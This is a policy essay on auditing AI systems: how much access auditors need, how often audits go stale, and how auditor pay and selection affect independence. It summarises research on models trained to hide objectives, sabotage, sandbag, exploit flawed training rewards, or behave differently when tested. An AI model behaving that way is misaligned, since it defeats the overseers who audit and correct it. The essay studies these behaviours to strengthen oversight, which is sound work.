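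This gives the two sides something to negotiate over. A hiring vendor that won't reveal its model could reasonably offer a fairness auditor many more queries instead. The same offer would be useless to an auditor who suspects the vendor of swapping answers. It is much less certain how many extra queries would make up for a given loss of access. Two of the three tasks used toy classifiers and artificial data, and another kind of probe might do better with the same resources. Working out the number also requires full access and knowledge of the right answers, which an auditor who is still negotiating doesn't have. The grid also left out documents and interviews, so it can't show how many queries a set of decision records is worth.

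### The search for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues tested the value of access with human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training was scored, and to hide that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only send the model prompts failed.

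The result suggests that access can decide an audit, but one team's failure is weak evidence. That team may have been less skilled or less lucky, and people who know the answer can't replay the game. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to the agents' success. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

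AuditBench widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or fostering emotional attachment in users. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. White-box tools improved results on the easiest group of models but, on average, slightly worsened them on those trained most firmly not to confess.

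This seems to contradict the original game, but Sheshadri and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The investigator often used its tools badly, followed false leads, or failed to see what the evidence meant. It also couldn't search the training data. An auditor that lacks the skill to use white-box access may therefore gain little from it, which is a reason to ask about an auditor's staff as well as its access.

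In a further game, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested one of Anthropic's own procedures on five versions of a Claude model, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work openly. An Anthropic researcher identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor that had produced the test conversations flagged only one saboteur in its overall report. It had recorded damning conversations with the other two, but that evidence was lost when it reduced thousands of transcripts to averages and a summary. An outside auditor who received only the summary would have missed two of the three saboteurs, even though nobody had tried to deceive anyone. This is a strong argument for giving auditors the raw records.

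### What a clean result is worth

Unlike these games, a real audit has no known answer. Models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. A company can also show an auditor answers that don't represent what its customers get. In either case, the auditor may do everything properly, miss a problem and truthfully report that it found nothing.

Deeper access reduces this problem but does not remove it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that testers could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities, even when they could examine the models' internals. The testers also suspected models that were hiding nothing. Further training did bring out the hidden abilities, which is a good reason to let auditors fine-tune a model as well as observe it. Treutlein and colleagues did not try their procedure on saboteurs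 that could recognise a test, so its success does not show that it would work on them.

The value of a clean audit result depends on how often the audit catches flaws. As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw and that the audit never flags a sound model. On the hardest group in AuditBench, the investigator's success rate averaged about 22 per cent across tools. An audit that caught flaws at that rate would pass 978 models, 78 of them flawed, so a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. The best tool on the easiest group succeeded about 87 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance would fall to about 1.4 per cent.

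A discovered failure is therefore much firmer evidence than a clean result. The auditor should state what access it had, which version it tested, and how often its methods find planted problems. Without that last figure, a reader can't tell the 8 per cent audit from the 1.4 per cent one.

### Trade secrets, privacy and theft

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Even the numbers available with grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design. Training data and usage logs may contain personal information. Thieves could steal the weights, and criminals could use a version of the model that refuses no requests. Charnock and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how between them, and that supervising auditors takes staff time and can delay a release.

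A stronger objection came from Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and most of the experiments above count against it.

Most of the serious worries are about how an auditor sees the material, not whether they see it. One solution is to keep everything on the company's servers. The auditor submits an analysis, the company's system runs it on the model, and only the result is returned. The auditor can first develop the analysis on a mock model with mock data. A similar arrangement lets an auditor query a dataset without copying people's records. Casper and colleagues warned that making such a system both flexible and secure was still an open problem, since a determined person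 might reconstruct parts of a model from other information.

Auditors can also work in a secure room on the company's premises, which costs more but lets them investigate much more freely. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The few auditors allowed to see the most sensitive material can form a clean team, which passes only its conclusions to colleagues. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive to share. An auditor should accept this only as a last resort, given how much the automated summary lost in Anthropic's test.

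Ordinary security measures can address much of the remaining risk of leaks. Companies can issue temporary accounts, limit each auditor to the files the work requires, and record which files each one opens. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk to about the level that employees already pose. They point out that AI companies regularly hire researchers from competitors, and that these researchers bring their knowledge with them. The comparison is reasonable, though nobody has measured either risk. A company may also have less control over a visiting auditor than over its own staff, unless the law backs their agreement.

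A company may still refuse every arrangement. In court, if a party withholds evidence under its control without a good excuse, the judge or jury may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the evidence would have hurt the party's case. Financial auditors are more cautious and instead qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client withholds evidence they need.

An AI auditor could combine the two approaches. Suppose the chatbot company says it ran its cyberattack tests before release but won't show the logs. If the logs contain customers' data and the company offers an edited copy or a supervised reading, it has a good reason to withhold the originals and the auditor can continue. If it refuses those options too, the auditor should at least report the claim as unsupported. If the company plainly has the logs and could show them safely, the auditor could go further and infer that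 the logs would not support the claim.

That stronger step would be fair only if someone neutral could decide whether the refusal was reasonable. Casper and colleagues propose a procedure for developers to contest particular requests, which could serve this purpose. The inference should also apply only to the claim in question, since missing test logs are not evidence that the company guards its weights badly.

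## How often should an AI system be audited?

A clean audit result applies to the version the auditor examined, but companies keep changing their systems. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how well such a result holds after a year. Facchini asked language models to act as a venture capital fund and decide, from a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

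The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. When Facchini tried to repeat it a year later with identical prompts, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and a hosting platform had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service used in the first round. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and its pattern of bias had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and a preference for founders with French names had disappeared. The change was statistically clear only when all nine measured biases were considered together; no single bias passed the strictest test.

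DeepSeek's replacement model favoured elite founders in a different way. The old model gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more on average than the other founders it funded. The new model gave them only about €9,000 more but funded them much more often. Anyone relying on the old audit would have looked for bias in the amounts awarded and could have missed the bias in who got funded.

The old results were still of some use, since every model favoured elite founders in each of the 16 runs. Facchini concludes that a bias can persist across a class of models while evidence of its size in any one model goes out of date. The study covered a single task and repeated each of the 2026 runs only once, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation. Still, an employer with a year-old audit of a tool built on such a model would know roughly what kind of bias to expect, but not how much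 the current version has.

### Fixed dates

The simplest remedy is to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule. If the law requires an audit of the hiring tool every January, the vendor can't postpone it because of a product launch or because it expects a bad result. If auditors use the same measures, readers can compare reports across years and vendors. Audit firms can also predict their workload and hire and train people for it, which matters because the field is so short of experts.

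In internal auditing generally, auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Most rules for outside audits of AI and online platforms also use a yearly interval.

| Scheme | What it examines | Interval | What a change between dates triggers |
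|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Bias in automated hiring tools | Audit no more than a year old | No explicit duty to re-audit |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms' compliance with the act | At least yearly | The platform's own risk assessment before it launches a critical new function |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How a company manages its AI | Three-year cycle with yearly checks | The company notifies the certifier, which may visit early |
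| Anthropic's risk reports | The company's own account of its catastrophic risks | About six months so far | Outside tests of some new models |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A frontier developer's compliance with the bill | Yearly | No explicit duty to re-audit |

Anthropic's reports are not audits, although METR has reviewed parts of them. The second report covers February to July 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists.

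Annual audits suit some subjects better than others. A company's way of managing AI may change little in a year, but a frontier developer may replace its main model several times. A fixed audit date also gives the company time to prepare.

Research on inspections in other fields gives mixed evidence on how much preparation affects results. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* reports that Finnish inspectors gave the top grade in 50.6 per cent of announced visits and 37.8 per cent of unannounced ones. They gave the second-lowest grade in 6.5 per cent of announced visits and 16.2 per cent of unannounced ones. Dairies, however, did slightly better in unannounced visits. These were ordinary inspections rather than a randomised experiment, so differences between the premises may explain part of the gap.

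In hospitals, by contrast, a Danish trial found that unannounced visits were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. The trial did not examine whether surprise visits improved the hospitals' safety culture, which is a main reason for making them. Australia nevertheless made short-notice visits compulsory for its hospitals after a trial in 2017. Short notice can mean as little as 48 hours.

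A possible explanation for both results is that notice mostly helps with things an organisation can fix quickly. In Finland, some of the largest differences were in whether the business displayed its last inspection report, how cleanly it stored food and what its staff wore. Similarly, a chatbot company with a month's notice could tighten a filter or train the model on questions it expects, but it would find it much harder to invent a year of consistent decision records. Surprise is therefore most useful for testing behaviour, and such tests are easy to run because an auditor can open an ordinary customer account and send prompts on any day. Interviews and document reviews are less affected by advance notice.

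More frequent audits shorten the time a problem can go unnoticed, but they take staff away from other work, including safety work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* warns of "assurance fatigue" and would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident. Tired staff may also copy last quarter's answers instead of checking again.

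One compromise is to audit rarely until something looks wrong. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) includes such a policy in its simulations. The auditor checks a company in the fourth and eighth of twelve rounds, but if it finds a suspicious gap, it checks every remaining round. This spares honest companies a good deal of work, but a company that deceives the auditor in the early rounds never triggers the extra checks.

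### How long does a result stay current?

A simple calculation shows how quickly audits can fall behind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that material changes to the chatbot arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per month. The chance that none has arrived t months after an audit is e^(−λt). If the auditor returns every T months and reports at once, averaging that chance over the interval gives the share of time for which the last audit still describes the system:

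share = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a system changes once every two months on average (λ = 0.5 per month), a yearly audit describes the current system about 17 per cent of the time, a quarterly audit 52 per cent and a monthly audit 79 per cent.

Real audits also take time. If the auditor publishes the result D months after the examined version was current, the share must be multiplied by e^(−λD), the chance that the system has not changed since. For a three-month delay, that chance is about 22 per cent.

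| Interval between audits | Immediate result | Two-week delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 17% | 13% | 4% |
| Three months | 52% | 40% | 12% |
| One month | 79% | 61% | 18% |

In this example, a yearly audit that takes two weeks does about as well as a quarterly audit that takes three months. Doing slow audits more often has limited benefit. If each audit took three months, even an auditor who started again after every change would be expensive and would have a current result only 22 per cent of the time.

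The results depend heavily on the assumed rate of change. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. The estimate leaves out smaller changes to filters and tools. With one change every 110 days, a yearly audit with no delay would be current 29 per cent of the time. If the vendor of the hiring tool changes it about once a year, the audit would be current 63 per cent of the time.

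Changes may also not come at random. If the company updates the chatbot exactly every two months and the auditor arrives at an arbitrary point between updates, the share of the year for which a yearly audit stays current falls from 17 to 8 per cent. The share is higher with random changes because some of the gaps between them are long. A company could also hold back its changes until the auditor has left, and the result would then be out of date almost immediately.

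The formula treats each material change as cancelling the whole audit, but a new email tool for the chatbot doesn't affect a finding about where the training data came from. An outdated conclusion can also remain true, as the one about the direction of the bias did in Facchini's study. The percentages therefore measure how often the auditor has examined the current version, not how often the audit's findings are true of it.

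An audit can become outdated even if the system stays the same. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor who had assessed the company's defences against the first kind of attack would have needed to reassess them, even if the company had changed nothing.

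### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

METR's review of part of Anthropic's second risk report shows how such delays add up. The report covered the period to 15 July, and Anthropic published it on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's review of the section on automated AI research came out on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the cut-off. At an illustrative rate of one material change every two months, the chance that nothing material had changed by then would be about 16 per cent. Anthropic did release new models on 1 September.

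The delay mattered because the section dealt with the pace of change. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

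METR said specifically that the models of 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning loses much of its value if outsiders learn nearly four months later that it may have been due. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

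A lighter review took almost as long. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of that report and appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the cut-off. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that investigation accounts for only part of the delay. Agreeing on access, waiting for the company's own report and clearing text for publication also take time, and companies could shorten all of these steps without making the audit less thorough.

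### Different intervals for different parts

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Their scheme combines periodic, event-triggered and continuous checks, and a lead auditor brings the results together.

A fixed calendar suits matters that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff feel able to raise concerns. These get a thorough review once or twice a year. If such arrangements change materially about once every two years, the formula gives a yearly review the same 79 per cent as monthly audits of the fast-changing chatbot.

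Releases, large training runs and serious incidents each prompt a separate review. The auditor checks whether the company applied the controls it had promised and whether its decision about the risk was sound. METR (2026) carried out a similar review before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, but it was an evaluation of the model's abilities, not a full audit. METR had access to the model for ten business days and also used the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. The summary came out on 1 September.

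METR (2026) also evaluated the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2. It published a summary on 9 November, 69 days after the previous one, but the observations in it dated from 23 September. By the time it was published, METR had completed a separate assessment of research at Anthropic with much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view. Even when an audit is tied to a release, its published findings can therefore lag behind what the auditor knows.

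Reviews tied only to public releases also miss models that a company uses internally but never releases. Anthropic's August report, for example, disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. Staff can use such a model every day without a review, so the first internal use of a more capable model should trigger one, as should its launch.

Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest, such as the chatbot's answers, its settings and the ways people use it. Software logs each change and alerts someone when the system departs from the conditions the auditor approved. A fault disclosed in Anthropic's August report shows why this could help. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats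 with contractors. An automatic count of conversations that bypassed the filters could have exposed the fault within days, but only if it had included the contractors' traffic. A yearly audit might have come months too late, and would have found the fault only if the auditor had sampled the right conversations.

Continuous monitoring, however, needs expensive tools, tight data security and people to check the alerts, and it covers only what someone has decided to measure. For example, a monitor that tracked only how much money DeepSeek's models gave to the founders they funded would have shown a shrinking bias, even though the gap in how often they funded elite and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Periodic reviews are still necessary, partly to check whether the monitors measure the right things.

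The last part of the scheme is an expiry rule. The auditor states the conditions on which each conclusion rests, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. When one of these changes materially, the auditor marks the affected conclusion as out of date, or lowers the confidence attached to it, until someone reviews the change. Brundage and colleagues note a similar rule in aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

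An expired conclusion means only that nobody independent has checked the present version of the system, which may still be safe. Companies or auditors can also state in advance which changes would leave a conclusion valid. In its 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic argued that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope, as METR noted. This avoids repeating an audit after every small update, but the auditor must agree to the scope, because a company has an interest in drawing it widely.

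### Who decides what counts as a material change?

An expiry rule works only if someone can say which changes are material. Financial auditors have established ways to decide whether a misstatement is large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing has no comparable consensus, even on how large a gain in a model's abilities should prompt a new review.

The company knows the most about changes to its own system but benefits from calling them minor. An auditor paid for each review has an incentive to call them major, and may not hear about some of them. A regulator has neither incentive but would struggle to write rules that keep up with the technology. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about planned changes, and auditors to avoid overreacting to them.

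A regulator or standards body could set a short list of changes that always trigger a review, such as a new underlying model, the removal of a filter, a tool that lets the system act in new ways, or a serious incident. The auditor would add others specific to the system when writing the report. The company would log every change, including those it considered trivial, and the auditor would check a sample of the log. Without this check, a company could avoid a review by splitting one large change into several small ones.

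The list can't refer only to the model's weights, because an auditor who compared only those would miss other changes that matter. Facchini found that Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company's infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model.

Firms that build products on someone else's model have even less control. The vendor of the hiring tool may change nothing while the supplier of the underlying model replaces it. Facchini examined the documents of six such suppliers in October 2026 and found stated notice periods of up to six months for established models, though Google stated none. In the two cases where promised notice could be compared with actual notice, the supplier had promised six months and given three. No contract guaranteed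 that a particular model would stay the same. Google had also begun redirecting requests for one model to its successor, while the old name still worked.

Facchini therefore recommends that every response identify the exact model version that produced it, and that users treat a retirement notice or redirect as a reason to re-audit. Version labels may not reveal every change, though. One Claude model's preference for elite founders grew noticeably within five weeks under the same version label, but with a single repeat, Facchini could not tell whether this was a real change or noise.

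The hiring vendor can guard against unannounced changes by regularly running the same kind of test and commissioning a new audit when the result moves by more than a set threshold. The threshold has to allow for chance. In the earlier example, the tool recommended 30 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the vendor drew a fresh sample of 100 women and 100 men each month, the measured gap would typically move by about 8 points between months even if the tool never changed. A threshold of 5 points would therefore trigger a new audit more often than not. The vendor would need larger samples, or a fixed set of test applications that it keeps secret from the model's supplier.

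## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who says that a change to the chatbot is material may delay the company's next release, and the company may hire someone else next time. Whether the auditor reports the change anyway depends on how independent they are. Financial auditors distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if no outside interest sways their judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such an interest. Outsiders have to go by appearances because they cannot inspect an auditor's motives. An auditor married to one of the chatbot company's managers might judge the company fairly, but a customer reading the report could not know that.

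### How auditors lose their independence

Fees are the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. A company that chooses its auditor can drop one that reports bad news, so the auditor risks losing years of future fees as well as the current one. An auditor can protect those fees without lying, by accepting a weak explanation, testing fewer versions or softening a sentence in the report.

Credit ratings offer some of the best evidence that this happens. A bond's issuer usually pays the agency that rates how likely the issuer is to repay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings diverged more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at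 stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between the agencies or teams may explain part of the results.

An auditor that also sells advice to the company it audits has more to lose by reporting problems. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so an honest report would have put about twice the audit fee at risk. US law now restricts the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. Selling advice also creates a second problem in AI, because a firm that helped the chatbot company design its safety tests would be judging its own work if it later audited them.

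An auditor's independence achieves little unless the auditor also gathers its own evidence. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its recorded cash probably did not exist. EY had audited the company for about a decade, and for several years it relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. The long relationship may have made EY less suspicious, but even a newly hired auditor would have missed the fraud if it had accepted the same documents.

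Owning shares in the audited company is a more direct conflict, since the auditor loses money if a bad report lowers their value. A rival's stake in the auditor can also matter. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, became an assessor of OpenAI in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) raises this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* but notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

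Staff who move between an auditor and the companies it audits bring useful knowledge but also conflicts of interest. Someone who has just left the audited company may be judging former colleagues' decisions, or may still own its shares. Someone who hopes to work there has a reason to please it. During METR's October assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures.

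Friendship between auditors and clients is harder to regulate because it involves no contract. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Bazerman, Loewenstein and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, auditors may sincerely believe they are being fair when they are not, and asking them to check themselves for bias will not help.

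An AI evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to the developer's next model, which threatens its independence much as the hope of repeat work would. METR has acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with companies influenced its choices in the Frontier Risk Report. Paying such an evaluator from another source would not remove this pressure.

### The Gujarat experiment

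The strongest evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state regulator.

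The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could bar auditors that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

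Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, during 2009 and 2010. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, so no plant could choose its auditor or dismiss one for a bad report. A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

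The colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the auditors' reports there were. For airborne dust, auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit, including 73 per cent just below it. The colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded the limit and only 19 per cent were just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did.

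Under the new rules, that gap shrank by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more truthfully when they had less to lose by it, rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

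The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping the readings from a few extremely dirty plants reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts without necessarily getting below the limit. These plants had good reason to respond, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities at about 10 per cent of the plants.

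The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. When auditors began receiving pay for accuracy, their readings rose sharply, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes support one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee did not cover the work, even an auditor assigned at random would cut corners.

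The old rules in Gujarat also give some evidence on rotation, which means replacing the auditor after a fixed term to prevent cosy relationships. False reporting was widespread despite the three-year limit. A likely reason is that an auditor leaving one plant still wanted other plants to hire it. The limit applied everywhere, so nobody can say how much worse reporting would have been without it. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation before the reforms of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. The case for rotation is weaker still for frontier AI, because each new auditor needs time to learn how a complicated company works, and few auditors can do the work.

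### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also arises when the chatbot company or the hiring vendor picks and pays its auditor. The finding that the same firms behaved differently under different rules should apply to AI audits too. It suggests that asking whether AI auditors are honest is less useful than asking what happens to them when they report something unwelcome.

A regulator could assign auditors at random, set their fee and recheck one audit in five. This would suit hiring tools better than chatbots, because many vendors sell hiring software, the measures used to audit it are fairly standard, and a second auditor could recalculate a fairness gap from the same records within days.

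A frontier AI audit is harder to recheck than a pollution audit in Gujarat, where a pollutant had a legal limit and a standard test. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer's safety case is convincing, and the developer may have changed its model before the second auditor arrives. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, but only a handful of organisations have the skills and clearances to examine a frontier developer.

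Spot checks deter cheating less when there are few audits. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20 per cent chance of an independent recheck, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If a frontier auditor issues three misleading reports, the chance at the same recheck rate is only about 49 per cent. Most frontier audits would therefore need at least a partial recheck.

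One substitute is to give auditors a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which the person paying the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The equivalent in AI would be to plant a hidden flaw in a test model, as in AuditBench, and pay auditors partly by how often they find such flaws. This would reward skill and diligence, but it would not reveal whether an auditor softens its report on a real client.

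Independent auditors would also change little if nobody acted on their reports. Between 26 and 36 per cent of the Gujarat plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules had no clear effect on that share. The plants that cut pollution were overseen by a regulator that could close them down.

### Rules about money, jobs and shares

Most proposed rules for AI auditors come from accounting and medicine. The least controversial forbids a lead auditor from owning shares in the company it audits. Anthropic accepts this principle and adds that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. A stricter rule would also cover ties to the company's competitors. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, for example, treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant when experts write medical guidelines. A panel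 member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

A company should also not be able to pay more for a good result. In 2008, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment upfront, and an AI auditor could do the same. The Gujarat bonuses did not break this rule, because they rewarded accurate readings whether or not the readings showed pollution within the limit.

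A cap on revenue from a single client limits how much an auditor fears losing that client. British rules bar a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10 per cent of its fee income, and the international code of ethics for accountants requires extra safeguards above 15 per cent. Neither threshold suits frontier AI well, because only six companies signed the White House commitments. A firm that audited all six and did nothing else would earn at least 16.7 per cent of its income from one of them. To stay below either threshold, it would need other work, preferably not advising AI companies.

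Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and its auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who asks for less.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman argues that its checks leave large gaps. Evaluators following it must disclose whether staff on the project also work for the company being evaluated or its direct competitors. No question specifically covers a job that ended recently, past consulting or a pending job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI helped with the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI,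 but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his previous job.

A public register of interests would fill such gaps cheaply. Each auditor would list its staff's recent employers, shares, close family ties and discussions about future jobs, as well as its own funders. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, already publishes part of this information. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. Donations from employees differ from a fee paid by their employer, but 32 per cent is more than double the accountants' 15 per cent threshold. Readers can see this from the disclosure, but they must judge for themselves whether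 it affects Transluce's independence.

### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but each option solves one problem and creates another.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Simple, and needs no new institution | The auditor wants the company to hire it again |
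| All developers, through a compulsory levy | No company can withhold money after a bad report | Needs a law, and companies may lobby over its terms |
| Developers, through a voluntary pool | Can start immediately | Contributors can leave or shape the pool's rules |
| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor misses a risk they cover | They have little reason to look for harms they don't cover |
| Philanthropists | The company pays nothing | Donors may have their own interests, and can stop giving |
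| Government | Can combine funding with legal powers | Struggles to recruit experts, and politicians may interfere |

Who chooses the auditor seems to matter more than who pays. Changing who pays is of little use if the company still chooses, because an auditor paid from a levy would still want to please a chatbot company that could pick another auditor next year. The company could pay the bill itself if a regulator chose the auditor and fixed the fee. However, the Gujarat researchers changed both who chose and who paid, so they could not separate the two effects.

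Insurers look like good candidates to choose and pay auditors because they have a financial reason to want accurate findings. But policies usually cap payouts, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the cap. Some insurers have also asked governments to rule on excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests they may prefer avoiding these risks to paying someone to study them.

Philanthropies and governments pay for much of the current evaluation work. METR lists foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. This money let evaluators start work before any law required it, but the funding depends on the priorities of a few donors and officials.

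A levy seems the best long-term choice for frontier developers, provided that someone other than the developers assigns the auditors. The cost should not be an obstacle for them. Brundage and colleagues give $1 million as the minimum for a second-level audit, so auditing six developers once would cost at least $6 million. A $1 million fee could ruin a small hiring vendor, so its levy would have to depend on its size.

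### The dispute over METR

The leading experts on frontier AI often know one another. In 2026, these relationships led to a public argument about METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents in August and began working inside Anthropic in October.

Critics cite METR's own statements that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

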